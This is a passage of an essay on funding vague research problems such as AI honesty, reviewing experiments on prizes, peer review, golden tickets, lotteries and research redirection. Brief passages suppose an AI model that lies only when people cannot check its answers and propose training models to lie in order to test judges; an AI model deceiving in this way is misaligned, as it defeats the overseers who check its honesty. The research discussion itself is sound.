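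A public ranking can be a strong incentive even if the funder never meant it as one and pays nothing for high scores. The structural biologists cut corners for credit alone, so publishing scores just to let people compare methods may not be safer than paying for them.

Proxies also become less informative as people learn to do well on them. ARC's organisers have released two new versions since 2019, and each let them test whether earlier gains carried over to unfamiliar problems. A funder who wants to use a proxy for many years should therefore budget for replacing it.

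Replacing a test doesn't help if the new version has the same gap. Harder honesty questions, for example, would still miss a model that lies only when people can't check its answers. Some critics already think alignment research favours tractable questions, and a large reward for scores on checkable questions would probably strengthen that tendency.

A low score would still be useful, because a model that lies about things people can check isn't reliably honest. So the funder could require a minimum score and pay nothing extra for exceeding it. In the ten-unit example, requiring five units of measured work would let the researcher spend the other five on work nobody can measure, and the value would stay at 5. The funder would still have to guess the right minimum.

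## Do stronger rewards improve open-ended work?

The sceptics' examples mostly concern rewards that drew people away from open-ended work. Economists have also tested whether rewards make open-ended work itself better, as advocates of prizes expect and advocates of long grants doubt. The results look contradictory, partly because a task can be unclear in different ways:

- The method may be unknown. A team locked in a room knows that it has to get out, but not how.
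- The criterion may be hidden. A client choosing a logo knows what she likes, but the designers have to guess.
- The criterion may be missing. Nobody, including the judge, has worked out what a good solution would be.

Vaguely specified problems have a missing criterion, and usually an unknown method too.

### Stories and imaginary cities

The most direct test is in *Creativity and Incentives* (Charness and Grieco, 2019), in which 328 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara had 20 minutes for a creative task. Some got a "closed" task with constraints. They could write an interesting story containing ten given words, such as "cow", "curve" and "forgive", or find a creative way to get from 27 to 6 using mathematical operations. Others got an "open" task, in which they could describe what they would create if they could invent things just by thinking of them, or imagine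 a town, city or society of the future.

Every student received $5 for turning up. One group earned another $9 whatever they wrote. A second group earned the same $9, but knew that five other students would anonymously rank their work for creativity against that of four rivals. A third group was ranked in the same way, but the ranking decided their pay, from $15 for first place down to $3 for fifth, so the average was still $9. Two outside judges later scored all the work from 1 to 10, without knowing which group each student was in. Neither the students nor the judges received a definition of creativity.

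| Average score | $9, no ranking | $9, with ranking | Prizes by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed tasks | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Open tasks | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Prizes raised scores on the closed tasks by about 0.8 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, compared with ranking alone. They made no detectable difference on the open tasks. The gap between the two effects is about 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the results don't rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.4 points on the open tasks.

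Charness and Grieco think that money works better on closed tasks because people can predict how judges will evaluate them. In a simplified version of their model, a person with skill $s$ chooses effort $e$ and produces work worth $q$:

$$e=s+r+b\varphi,\qquad q=s+\varphi e$$

Here $r$ is the extra effort people make when peers rank them, $b$ is the payment per unit of output, and $\varphi$ is how much each unit of effort improves the result. The more open the task, the smaller $\varphi$ is. Money adds $b\varphi^2$ to the value of the work and ranking adds $\varphi r$, so openness should weaken the effect of money more than the effect of ranking. It did, but the model doesn't fit very well. Ranking was about three quarters as effective on the open tasks as on the closed ones, so money should have been about 56 per cent as effective and added nearly half a point on the open tasks. Money added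 nothing there, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule the model out.

There are other reasons for caution. The judges agreed only slightly more on the closed tasks than on the open ones (a reliability of 0.76 compared with 0.69), so the closed tasks may not have been much more predictable. Only the closed tasks included a mathematical option, which Charness and Grieco acknowledge could have affected the results. It is also unclear whether the prizes made people work harder. In a manuscript of the paper, Charness and Grieco claim that prizes increased the length of answers to the verbal tasks, but they report averages for the closed story of 236 words without prizes and 168 with them.

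### Tin cans and locked rooms

*Incentivizing Creativity* (Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke, 2016) reports a much more encouraging result from an experiment with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Each group had an employer and four workers, who worked for three rounds of three minutes. Some workers did a routine task, moving sliders to the middle of a scale. Others thought of unusual uses for a sheet of paper, a tin can or a cord. They earned their employer one point for each workable idea (a tin can could be a scarecrow, but not a computer), one for each different category of idea, and one or two more for each idea that few other people had.

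Before the second round, some employers could offer the top half of their workers a €6 bonus, while others could give every worker an unconditional €3. The €6 bonus improved performance by about 0.7 standard deviations on both tasks, and workers produced more ideas, which were also slightly more original. Telling workers whether they were in the top half, without offering a bonus, had about a quarter of the effect.

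There was also no sign that the money destroyed people's interest in the task, as some psychologists had feared it would. In the third round, when the bonus was no longer available, previous winners still did about half a standard deviation better than similar people who had never competed, and losers did no worse than they had at the start.

The unconditional gift improved performance on the slider task by about 0.2 standard deviations but had no effect on the creative task. Bradler and colleagues suspected that workers wanted to return the favour but couldn't tell how much their ideas were worth, so they ran another version in which workers learned the value of their ideas and chose how much of it to pass on to the employer. Workers who had received a gift passed on more, although they didn't produce more. This is discouraging for grant makers who hope gratitude will replace incentives,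 but the case for long grants relies more on researchers' interest in the problem and their freedom to explore it.

Bonuses also seem to help when the goal is clear but the method isn't. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* (Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 3,000 people in escape rooms, where teams have 60 minutes to solve a series of puzzles and get out. A bonus made teams more likely to finish. The money itself improved performance, not just having a target. The bonus also helped a second group, who were probably less motivated to begin with, but it made them less willing to explore original solutions. This is a concern for funders of hard problems, where the familiar solutions may all fail.

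### Why the results differ

Money helped people think of uses for a tin can, which has countless uses, so having many possible answers can't be what makes money ineffective. It probably matters more whether people know what will score well. Bradler and colleagues explained their points system in advance, whereas students describing imaginary cities had to guess what strangers would find creative. If this is right, a funder can make a reward more effective by explaining what the judges value, provided the judges know. But Bradler's system also gave points for every extra idea, so people could score higher just by working faster.

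Rewards don't always improve results, even when the criterion for success is clear. Charness and Grieco describe an experiment by Erat and Gneezy with rebuses, which are picture puzzles with one correct solution. Rewards made people spend longer on the puzzles but didn't improve the results, and people did worse when they competed for a reward than when they earned a fixed amount for success. Erat and Gneezy suggest that competition put people under pressure. Extra effort may also do little for somebody waiting for a single insight, whereas an escape room contains many small puzzles that a team can divide up.

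The effect also depends on what the funder pays for. In another experiment that Charness and Grieco describe, Laske and Schroeder found that paying for the number of ideas, with or without a reward for novelty, produced more ideas and more novel ones but lowered their average quality. Pay can also come too early. The lemonade sellers explored less when they earned a share of profits from the first round onward.

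### More rivals and bigger top prizes

A funder can make a contest more competitive by admitting more people or by giving all the prize money to the winner. Both changes affect how hard people try and what risks they take, even if the total prize money stays the same.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined thousands of programming contests on the website TopCoder. When a contest had more competitors, the average competitor did worse, apparently because a smaller chance of winning gave everyone less reason to try. But more competitors also made it more likely that somebody would write an exceptional program. The loss of effort mattered more when it was fairly clear how to approach the problem. When the approach was uncertain, extra competitors discouraged people less and improved the best result.

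This supports the theory that large contests suit problems where entries vary widely. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and doubling the number of entrants from 10 to 20 lowers the average by five points. The best of 20 entries will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.54 for the best of 10. The best entry therefore improves only if the standard deviation is more than about 15 points.

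Logo designers, unlike the programmers, have to satisfy a client's taste rather than meet a clear goal they can test their work against. Gross (2020), in *Creativity under Fire*, studied online logo competitions in which clients rated designs while the contest was still running. He used software to measure how similar each design was to the designer's earlier ones. Designers who had a high rating and little competition tended to make small changes to designs the client already liked. Some competition encouraged them to try something more original, but heavy competition led them to stop taking part. Feedback can therefore reveal a hidden criterion but also give people a reason to stop exploring.

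*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) tested two prize structures in a weekend software contest in Mexico. Working alone or in teams, 184 people tried to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to good medical equipment. Half of the 132 entrants (individuals or teams) competed for a single prize of $15,000, while the other half competed for ten prizes ranging from $6,000 to $600 and totaling $15,000.

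The single prize didn't discourage submissions, even though participants in both groups said they preferred several prizes. In the single-prize group, 22 of 66 entrants submitted something, compared with 20 of 66 in the group offered several prizes. Industry experts ranked the single-prize entries almost 25 per cent higher for novelty, but there was no significant difference in overall quality or in any of the other four categories they judged. With only 42 submissions, this is suggestive evidence that a large top prize encourages unusual ideas.

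A large top prize encourages risk because someone who narrowly loses gets no more than someone who comes last. For example, ten entrants might compete for $1,000 using either a safe method, which always scores 6 out of 10, or a risky one, which scores 9 one time in five and 3 otherwise. If the other nine choose the safe method and ties are broken at random, an entrant competing for a single prize would win an average of $100 with the safe method and $200 with the risky one. If the money were split into five prizes of $200, the safe method would still win an average of $100, but the risky one only $40. If all ten took the risk, the average score would fall from 6 to 4.2, but the funder would have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one 9.

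This may still be consistent with Manso's argument that people explore only when failure is safe, because failure was fairly safe for the contestants in Mexico. They could lose on Sunday night and return to their jobs or studies on Monday. Failure is riskier for a researcher who has spent four years on an unsuccessful attempt and may then have no job.

### Short tasks and long research

| Study | Time allowed | What was unclear | Result |
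|---|---|---|---|
| Englmaier and colleagues, escape rooms | 60 minutes | The method | A bonus helped teams finish |
| Boudreau and colleagues, programming | Usually over an hour | The method, to varying degrees | More rivals improved the best result when the approach was uncertain |
| Bradler and colleagues, unusual uses | 3 minutes a round | Which ideas would be rare | A bonus helped, but a gift didn't |
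| Gross, logos | Days | The client's taste | Some competition increased originality, but heavy competition made people stop |
| Graff Zivin and Lyons, medical software | 54 hours | The method | One large prize increased novelty |
| Charness and Grieco, closed tasks | 20 minutes | The judges' taste, within constraints | Prizes helped |
| Charness and Grieco, open tasks | 20 minutes | The judges' taste | Prizes made no detectable difference |

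None of these studies tests a problem that lacks a criterion for success, because an experimenter can't measure whether rewards help without scoring the work and treating the score as correct. Even for the imaginary cities, answers counted as creative if the judges thought they were. But the judges could all admire an answer to the problem of making AI systems honest and be wrong. Higher scores would be weaker evidence of better work on vague problems, so the experiments may overestimate how much rewards improve that work.

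The longer time scale of research could make rewards more or less effective. Researchers who have years can discover what a good solution would look like, as Simon's architect does, so a problem that starts out like the imaginary cities may become more like the escape room, and a reward might then start to work. But years of work also give people time to learn what the judges like and neglect everything else. And while it is easy to try harder for an hour, a researcher may already be working as hard as she can, so a reward may change only what she works on.

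Most of the experiments also assigned people a task, while researchers can usually choose theirs. Grieco and Llerena let some participants choose between an open and a closed task. People who felt freer to explore were more likely to choose the open one. Those who saw a clearer goal were less likely to choose it, particularly when their pay depended on performance. A reward could therefore reduce how much work people do on vague problems, even if it doesn't make that work worse.

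A better experiment would run for longer and vary the reward separately from whether researchers know the judging criteria. A funder could recruit researchers to spend a year on the same vague problem. Half, chosen at random, would receive a fixed salary. The others would receive the same amount on average, but each person's pay would depend on the judges' scores. Some researchers in each half would see the judges' scoring guide in advance. Five years later, a new panel would reassess the work without knowing who had been in which group.

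If money helped only the people who saw the guide, funders should spend more time explaining what they want. If money raised the original scores but not the later ones, it would have encouraged people to please the judges without making more progress. If it improved the later scores even for people who never saw the guide, advocates of prizes would have good evidence for the part of their case that is hardest to prove.

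The funder would need roughly 350 researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a contrast of 0.6 standard deviations, which is about the size of the contrast between closed and open tasks. At $150,000 each, that would cost about $52 million. Detecting a contrast half as large would require four times as many researchers. Much of the money would pay for research that the funder wanted anyway, but few vague problems have even 350 people who could work on them.

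## Can judges recognise good work on an unclear problem?

That experiment would be informative only if the second panel could tell good work from bad. Every way of funding research depends on someone being able to do this. A grant committee judges a plan before the work begins, a programme director judges the work partway through, and a prize jury judges it at the end.

Suppose a prize for solving a vague problem attracts 200 entries, and two of them are sound. The judge is fairly good, accepting 80 per cent of sound entries and only 5 per cent of unsound ones. On average she accepts 1.6 sound entries and 9.9 unsound ones, so only about 14 per cent of the entries she accepts are sound. If $\pi$ is the share of all entries that are sound, $r$ the chance that she accepts a sound one and $f$ the chance that she accepts an unsound one, the sound share of what she accepts is

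$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

| Situation | Sound entries accepted | Unsound entries accepted | Share of accepted entries that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge as described | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| She accepts every sound entry | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17% |
| She accepts only 1% of unsound entries | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Two such judges must both accept, and they make independent mistakes | 1.3 | 0.5 | 72% |
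| 2,000 people enter, but still only two entries are sound | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.6% |

Getting better at spotting good work hardly helps this judge, because nearly all her mistakes come from taking some of the 198 bad entries for good ones. Adding a second judge helps a great deal, but only if the two judges make different mistakes. Experts on a vague problem have often read the same papers and may find the same wrong argument convincing, in which case the second judge helps very little.

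### How well reviewers agree and predict

In 2018, Pier and colleagues reported that reviewers who rated the same NIH applications hardly agreed about how good they were. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, summarises similar findings from other funders. Graves and colleagues (2011) simulated what would have happened if an Australian funder had drawn different reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that actually won, 59 per cent would sometimes have lost, and only 9 per cent of all the applications won every time. Discussion doesn't reliably help. In panels modelled on the NIH's, it made members of the same panel agree more but made different panels agree less.

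Li and Agha, on the other hand, reported in 2015 that NIH grants with better review scores went on to earn more citations. Both findings can be true, because an average of many unreliable scores can contain information that a single score mostly hides. Suppose that any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, and that the rest of each score is independent noise. The average of $n$ scores then has a correlation with the verdict of a very large panel of

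$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, this is 0.45 for one reviewer, 0.65 for three and 0.91 for twenty.

A study of thousands of grants can also detect a relationship that is too weak to help anyone choose between two applications. Wang cites an analysis by Lauer and colleagues (2015) of 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. When one grant had produced a paper in the most-cited tenth and another hadn't, the first had the better review score about 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

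That comparison is a little unfair to reviewers because it includes only funded grants, so it can't show how well they reject hopeless applications. When extra government money let the same institute fund 165 applications that had missed the usual cutoff, those grants received about as many citations per dollar as the 458 that had met it. But those 165 had presumably only just missed it. Reviewers may be reasonably good at excluding the worst work but poor at ranking the rest.

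A bigger problem with using citations to check reviewers is that the people who cite a paper belong to the same field as the people who scored the proposal. If the whole field has the wrong idea about a vague problem, its reviewers will favour work based on that idea and its researchers will cite it. The scores will then predict citations well, but neither that nor agreement among reviewers will show that the reviewers were right.

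### Whether judges penalise novelty and risk

Good work on a vague problem may look strange at first, so it matters whether judges penalise strangeness. In an experiment that assigned research proposals to expert evaluators, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that more novel proposals got lower scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports that the evaluators were also harsher on proposals within their own field, perhaps because experts see more of what could go wrong.

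Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined more than 100,000 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They used each grant's publications to estimate how risky the research had been, then checked whether the NIH renewed the grant. It did so about 45 per cent of the time. The table compares the highest tenth on each measure of risk with the lowest tenth, allowing for differences such as the researcher's age, past citations and institution.

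| Sign of risk | How they measured it | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | The gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the grant's best-scoring paper without citing the work it drew on | 11.1 points lower |
| Changing direction | The share of keyword pairs that were new to the researcher | 6.9 points lower |
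| Standing out | The share of keyword pairs that no other grant holder under the same review committee had proposed to study | 4.0 points lower |

Some of this penalty may be sensible, since a grant with extreme results has by definition produced at least one paper that few people cited. Researchers who have changed direction may also prefer to apply for a new grant, and public records don't show who asked for a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt say they found associations and can't prove that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

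Some evidence suggests that the penalty for risky work is too large. It was generally larger for new researchers, whose prospects are hardest to judge, and on two of the four measures it was larger in novel areas. If committees hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky projects they fund should do better than the safe ones. Patents cited the later papers from risky grants more often, although for extreme results this reversed after an adjustment for the grant's earlier output.

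Novelty itself seemed to help. Grants whose papers used recently invented combinations of keywords were more likely to win renewal, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. The most likely reason this differs from the result of the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues is that their evaluators saw only plans, while the NIH's committees saw new ideas that had already led to publications. If so, judges favour new ideas that have already worked, but a researcher with an untried approach to a vague problem needs the money before then.

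How a funder combines scores also matters. The NIH averages them, on a scale from 1 (the best) to 9. If ten reviewers give a proposal 1, ten give it 4 and ten give it 7, it ranks the same as one that all thirty give a 4. Carson and colleagues showed biomedical researchers real project summaries with invented sets of thirty scores and asked which projects they would fund first. On average, the researchers preferred proposals that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse for each extra unit of variance. This implies they would accept an average about 0.6 points worse for the proposal scored 1, 4 and 7 than for the one scored 4 by everyone.

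Researchers who knew the most about a proposal's subject had the strongest preference for proposals that divided reviewers. But in a second experiment, people who had to cut their budget tended to drop the divisive projects, and people who got more money didn't add many. Carson and colleagues estimate that following the experts' preferences would change about a tenth of funding decisions. These results are good evidence of what scientists want to fund, but they can't show that divisive proposals turn out better. ARPA-E's directors made similar choices, and the projects they chose did about as well as others.

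### Golden tickets

One remedy is to let a single reviewer overrule the rest. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a vote that guarantees funding for one proposal. This is often called a golden ticket, and the US National Science Foundation proposed trials of it in its 2027 budget request. Supporters hope the lone reviewer has noticed something that the average score hides, though that reviewer may simply be wrong.

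In one set of Swiss applications, 53 of the 239 that failed had at least one reviewer who rated them above the cutoff, so a golden ticket might have rescued them. Nobody has published a study of how proposals funded by golden tickets turned out, so Wang simulated the tickets' effect using papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. He took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024 and supposed that the conference could have accepted some of these, enough to increase the number of accepted papers by 10 per cent each year. He then compared ways of choosing the extra papers, measuring each by how often other researchers cited its choices over two years.

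| How the extra papers are chosen | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher | 4.1 to 8.7 higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher | 3.6 to 8.5 higher |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 points higher | 0.3 lower to 4.3 higher |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | 1.1 points lower | 3.6 lower to 1.0 higher |

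Wang measured unusual enthusiasm by the gap between a paper's two highest scores, after removing the part of the gap that the average score could predict. The last row tests whether one reviewer's strong support predicts anything that the average doesn't, and apparently it doesn't. He also compared 698 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Their citations were practically the same.

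A reviewer with a real ticket would probably choose the paper she liked best, not the one with the largest gap between her score and the next one. That is closer to the rule in the second row of the table, which worked nearly as well as the average score. But the rule's advantage disappeared when Wang adjusted for the average, so it seems to work mainly because papers with one very high score tend to have good scores overall. If that is also true of grants, a funder with money left over would do at least as well by funding the next proposals on the list.

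I would not expect this to settle the argument.

A reviewer who has only one ticket may think harder about using it than about any score, and Wang could find no citation record for three papers in ten. Percentiles also stop at 100, so a paper that transformed the field would score barely higher than a popular one, while advocates of golden tickets care mostly about the rare paper that transforms a field. The machine-learning reviewers were also judging finished papers in a field with clear benchmarks. A lone supporter may know more than the other reviewers when the problem is vague, but advocates of golden tickets now have to show this, and Villum Fonden's records would be the obvious place to look for evidence.

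### Lotteries and later verdicts

If reviewers can't reliably rank the better applications, a funder could choose among them by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already does this in one scheme, drawing lots among the applications that pass review. Heyard and colleagues (2022) suggest drawing lots only among applications near the cutoff. Both schemes still use reviewers' judgments, which is sensible because choosing by average score clearly beat a lottery over all of Wang's rejected papers.

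A lottery won't penalise a strange idea that reaches the draw, but the reviewers may already have screened it out. Lotteries also suit grants much better than prizes. A grant drawn at random pays for an attempt, and the funder may learn something from that attempt. If the judge of the 200 entries drew one winner from those she had accepted, the prize would still go to an unsound entry about 86 per cent of the time.

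Another remedy is to judge the work later. Azoulay and Greenblatt mention Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours depend on new blood vessels. Scientists were so sceptical of it that few built on it for over a decade. Judges who looked at it later had much more evidence. If waiting lowers the share of unsound entries that a judge accepts from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of her choices that are sound rises from 14 to 45 per cent, which may justify some of the drawbacks of paying researchers late.

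But the delay helps only if other researchers use the result or try to break it in the meantime. A method for making AI systems honest could be popular for ten years without anyone trying hard to break it.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

Judging is easier when a machine can do part of it, as in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by an unreleased AI model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, the proof-checking software.

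For those results, $f$ is close to zero as long as the code states the right problem. Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript also ruined two others that relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

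Experts also disagreed about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. An expert who rejects a paper because it is unreadable may reject a correct proof.

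Even a perfect proof checker can't detect missing citations or measure a result's importance. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results, all with Lean proofs. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Mathematicians often judge importance by the new questions a result raises, as The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) explains, and some are even disappointed when a proof leaves nothing more to ask.

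Judging solutions has also become expensive compared with producing them. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding those ten earlier solutions at roughly $2,000. In First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, the organisers found some first-round solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers paid expert graders for the second round.

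The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, has announced a $15 million programme to help. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing $5 million each, and the foundation will choose what to support, including workshops where mathematicians evaluate AI-assisted results and develop shared standards (NDTV, 2026). If all the money went on checking the 722 manuscripts, there would be about $21,000 for each, but the programme has to cover much more.

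The foundation, not the companies, will sensibly award the money. An independent advisory group on mathematics and AI has recommended that companies not choose which experts see their results first. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group worried about unequal access, biased selection and companies using the experts' reputations to gain credibility. A prize funder that picks judges sympathetic to its view of a vague problem creates much the same risk.

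AI systems could soon write thousands of plausible entries for a prize on a vague problem too, as in the last row of the 200-entry table. Mathematicians can ask for a proof that the Lean software can check before they read an entry, but judges of work on AI honesty have no such filter. They would have to limit entries, charge a fee or read many worthless ones.

### How to test the judges

A funder could measure how often a judge makes mistakes by giving her entries whose quality it already knows. If she accepts 5 per cent of unsound entries, measuring that rate to within two percentage points would take about 450 of them, which experts could write by hiding a flaw in a plausible argument. If she recognises 80 per cent of sound entries, about 60 would be enough to measure that rate to within ten points, but on a vague problem nobody knows which entries are sound.

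Researchers could test judges on a small version of the problem with a known answer. For example, they could train several AI models to lie about particular topics and ask judges to predict, from written proposals alone, which detection methods would catch them. They would then run the methods and count the judges' mistakes. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, although a model that people have trained to lie may be easier to catch than one that has learned to lie by itself.

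The funder should also test judges on real proposals. Two panels would separately score the same applications and write down their predictions. The funder would also support some of the rejected applications, chosen at random, to see how they turned out. After five or ten years, it would check which methods had survived attempts to break them. The judges would have to do better than a simple rule, such as funding whoever has the most citations. Agreement between the panels would not be enough, since both could make the same mistake.

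Nobody seems to have tested judges of alignment research this way. That includes the judges who assessed proposals for eliciting latent knowledge and the outside experts who reviewed papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Until somebody tests such judges, a funder can at least ask them to write down what evidence would change their minds, and pay a few people to look for it.

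## Does money change what researchers study?

Even excellent judges can only choose among the proposals they receive. If few people are working on a vague problem, its funder also has to attract more researchers, and money may not do that. The Victorian prizes for farm machinery, for example, had no detectable effect on whether inventors switched to a different kind of machine.

Money for a topic can have four effects, and only two of them increase the amount of research on it.

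| Response | Papers that claim to be about the topic | Research on the topic | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researchers move to it | More | More | Their old subjects lose them |
| Newcomers enter, such as doctoral students | More | More | Other fields may lose recruits |
| People relabel their existing work | More | The same | Nothing |
| Salaries rise | The same | The same | Other employers may have to pay more |

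If a foundation announced large grants for research on AI honesty, a group that already tests chatbots for factual mistakes could apply by describing the same tests as honesty research. The foundation would see a growing field, even though nobody had changed what they did.

### Higher pay and new researchers

In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that much of the US government's extra spending on research just raises researchers' pay. Salaries make up most of the cost of research, and training a scientist takes years, so a government that suddenly spends more has to compete for existing scientists. He found that pay rose particularly in defence-related fields, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that studies that ignored this effect might overstate the benefits of research spending by 30 to 50 per cent.

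The size of the effect depends on how readily people enter a field when pay rises. Suppose a field's whole budget goes on salaries, and each 1 per cent rise in pay attracts $\eta$ per cent more researchers. Doubling the budget then multiplies the number of researchers by

$$2^{\eta/(1+\eta)}$$

If $\eta$ is 0.25, the number of researchers in the field rises by 15 per cent and their pay by 74 per cent. If $\eta$ is 1, both rise by 41 per cent. A small foundation is unlikely to affect salaries across a whole discipline, but it could easily affect them in a speciality with only a few dozen qualified people.

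Higher pay and bigger budgets may attract more students over time. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, present preliminary estimates for the US Department of Energy. Congress rarely gives the department exactly what it requests for each technology. They used the unpredictable part of the difference, on the assumption that it reflects politics and not the technology's scientific promise. Doubling the accumulated funding for a technology seems to produce between 15 and 32 per cent more doctoral dissertations on it, at a cost of $3 million to $6 million for each extra dissertation. (The money also pays for other things, including patents.)

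Some of these newcomers may have only relabelled their work. Dugoua and colleagues identified energy dissertations by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so a physics student who added "solar cells" to her title could count as an energy researcher. When they checked their word list against official patent categories, it matched only 36 per cent of energy patents, and 38 per cent of the patents it matched were about something else.

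### The price of changing direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get established scientists to change direction. He studied funding calls in which the NIH set aside about $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared the terms in each call's research objectives with those in a scientist's earlier abstracts to measure how far the scientist would have to change topic, as the American Council on Science and Health explains. He then looked at who applied.

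Scientists were much more likely to apply for funding when the topic was close to their existing work. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30 per cent. Changes of that size are common in the data, but none of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), similarly suggested that even a fairly small change required four times the usual funding.

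The published article describes the necessary funding as an expected amount. If the $4 million is also an expected amount, a scientist with a one in five chance of winning would need the prospect of a $20 million grant. Myers's model accounts for competition between applicants, but it presumably can't be used to distinguish scientists who refused to change topics from those who never noticed the call for applications. Some of the apparent reluctance may therefore take little money to overcome.

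Myers also tested whether winning changed what scientists did. At the NIH, proposals on similar science go to the same reviewers but compete for money within the institute responsible for a particular disease. Two equally good proposals can have different chances because one institute has more to spend that year. Using these differences, Myers found that winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four or five years.

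Targeted calls can still be a good investment, even though getting scientists to change topics is expensive. Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But he knew of no grant meant only to let a laboratory change its focus. A funder of a neglected problem could offer one, paying for a year of training and failed first attempts without expecting any papers.

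### Energy grants and Swedish calls

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compares the publications of scientists funded by the US Department of Energy and National Science Foundation (NSF) with those of a matched control group. After the grant, the funded scientists' research shifted toward the grant's topic more than the control group's did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E grants and smaller for general NSF calls.

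ARPA-E's stated aims include bringing new people into clean energy, and its directors can choose an outsider whom a committee would have rejected. Scientists who answer a general call can propose work they already planned to do. But part of the difference in how much researchers change topic may reflect what they studied before. A battery chemist who wins a battery grant barely has to change topic, so a programme that recruits outsiders will show larger changes even if its money is no more effective at getting researchers to switch.

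The Sloan Foundation, which funded the project, pointed out that established researchers who move to a subject ARPA-E funds leave the one they were studying. This is a loss if the earlier subject was equally important.

A bigger difficulty is that a scientist who applies for a grant on a new topic may already have decided to work on it. Comparing her with scientists who have similar publications doesn't account for this. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) partly avoids the problem by also following rejected applicants, who had shown the same interest in the topic.

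One study covered 21 calls for proposals from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018, on subjects such as cybersecurity and materials for energy. The foundation received 1,234 applications and funded 152. Software scored how similar each scientist's papers were to the text of the call, for the five years before it and the five years after. The comparison group consisted of Swedish scientists in the same fields who hadn't applied, matched by seniority, output, earlier similarity to the call and other factors.

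The working paper, Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, reports these differences:

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call |
|---|---|
| All applicants, compared with people who didn't apply | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Rejected applicants, compared with people who didn't apply | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Winners, compared with rejected applicants | None detectable |

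Winners didn't publish detectably more than rejected applicants. This makes it less likely that they hired more people and published on more subjects, which would have hidden a shift in the average paper. Young male winners even seemed to move away from the topic compared with those who lost, although this estimate was only weakly significant.

Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing an application gives people ideas and collaborators, and that unsuccessful applicants then find money elsewhere. In that case most of the effect comes from announcing the grant, as with a prize, and a funder could spend less effort on holding winners to their plans. It would still have to fund some applicants, or people would stop applying. The other explanation is that applicants were already moving towards the topic. Mancuso and Broström expected this to matter less for narrow calls, because it is harder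 to fit existing work to them. But Myers found that scientists mostly apply to narrow calls that are close to what they already do. In the published version, Mancuso and Broström rightly don't claim to have separated the two explanations.

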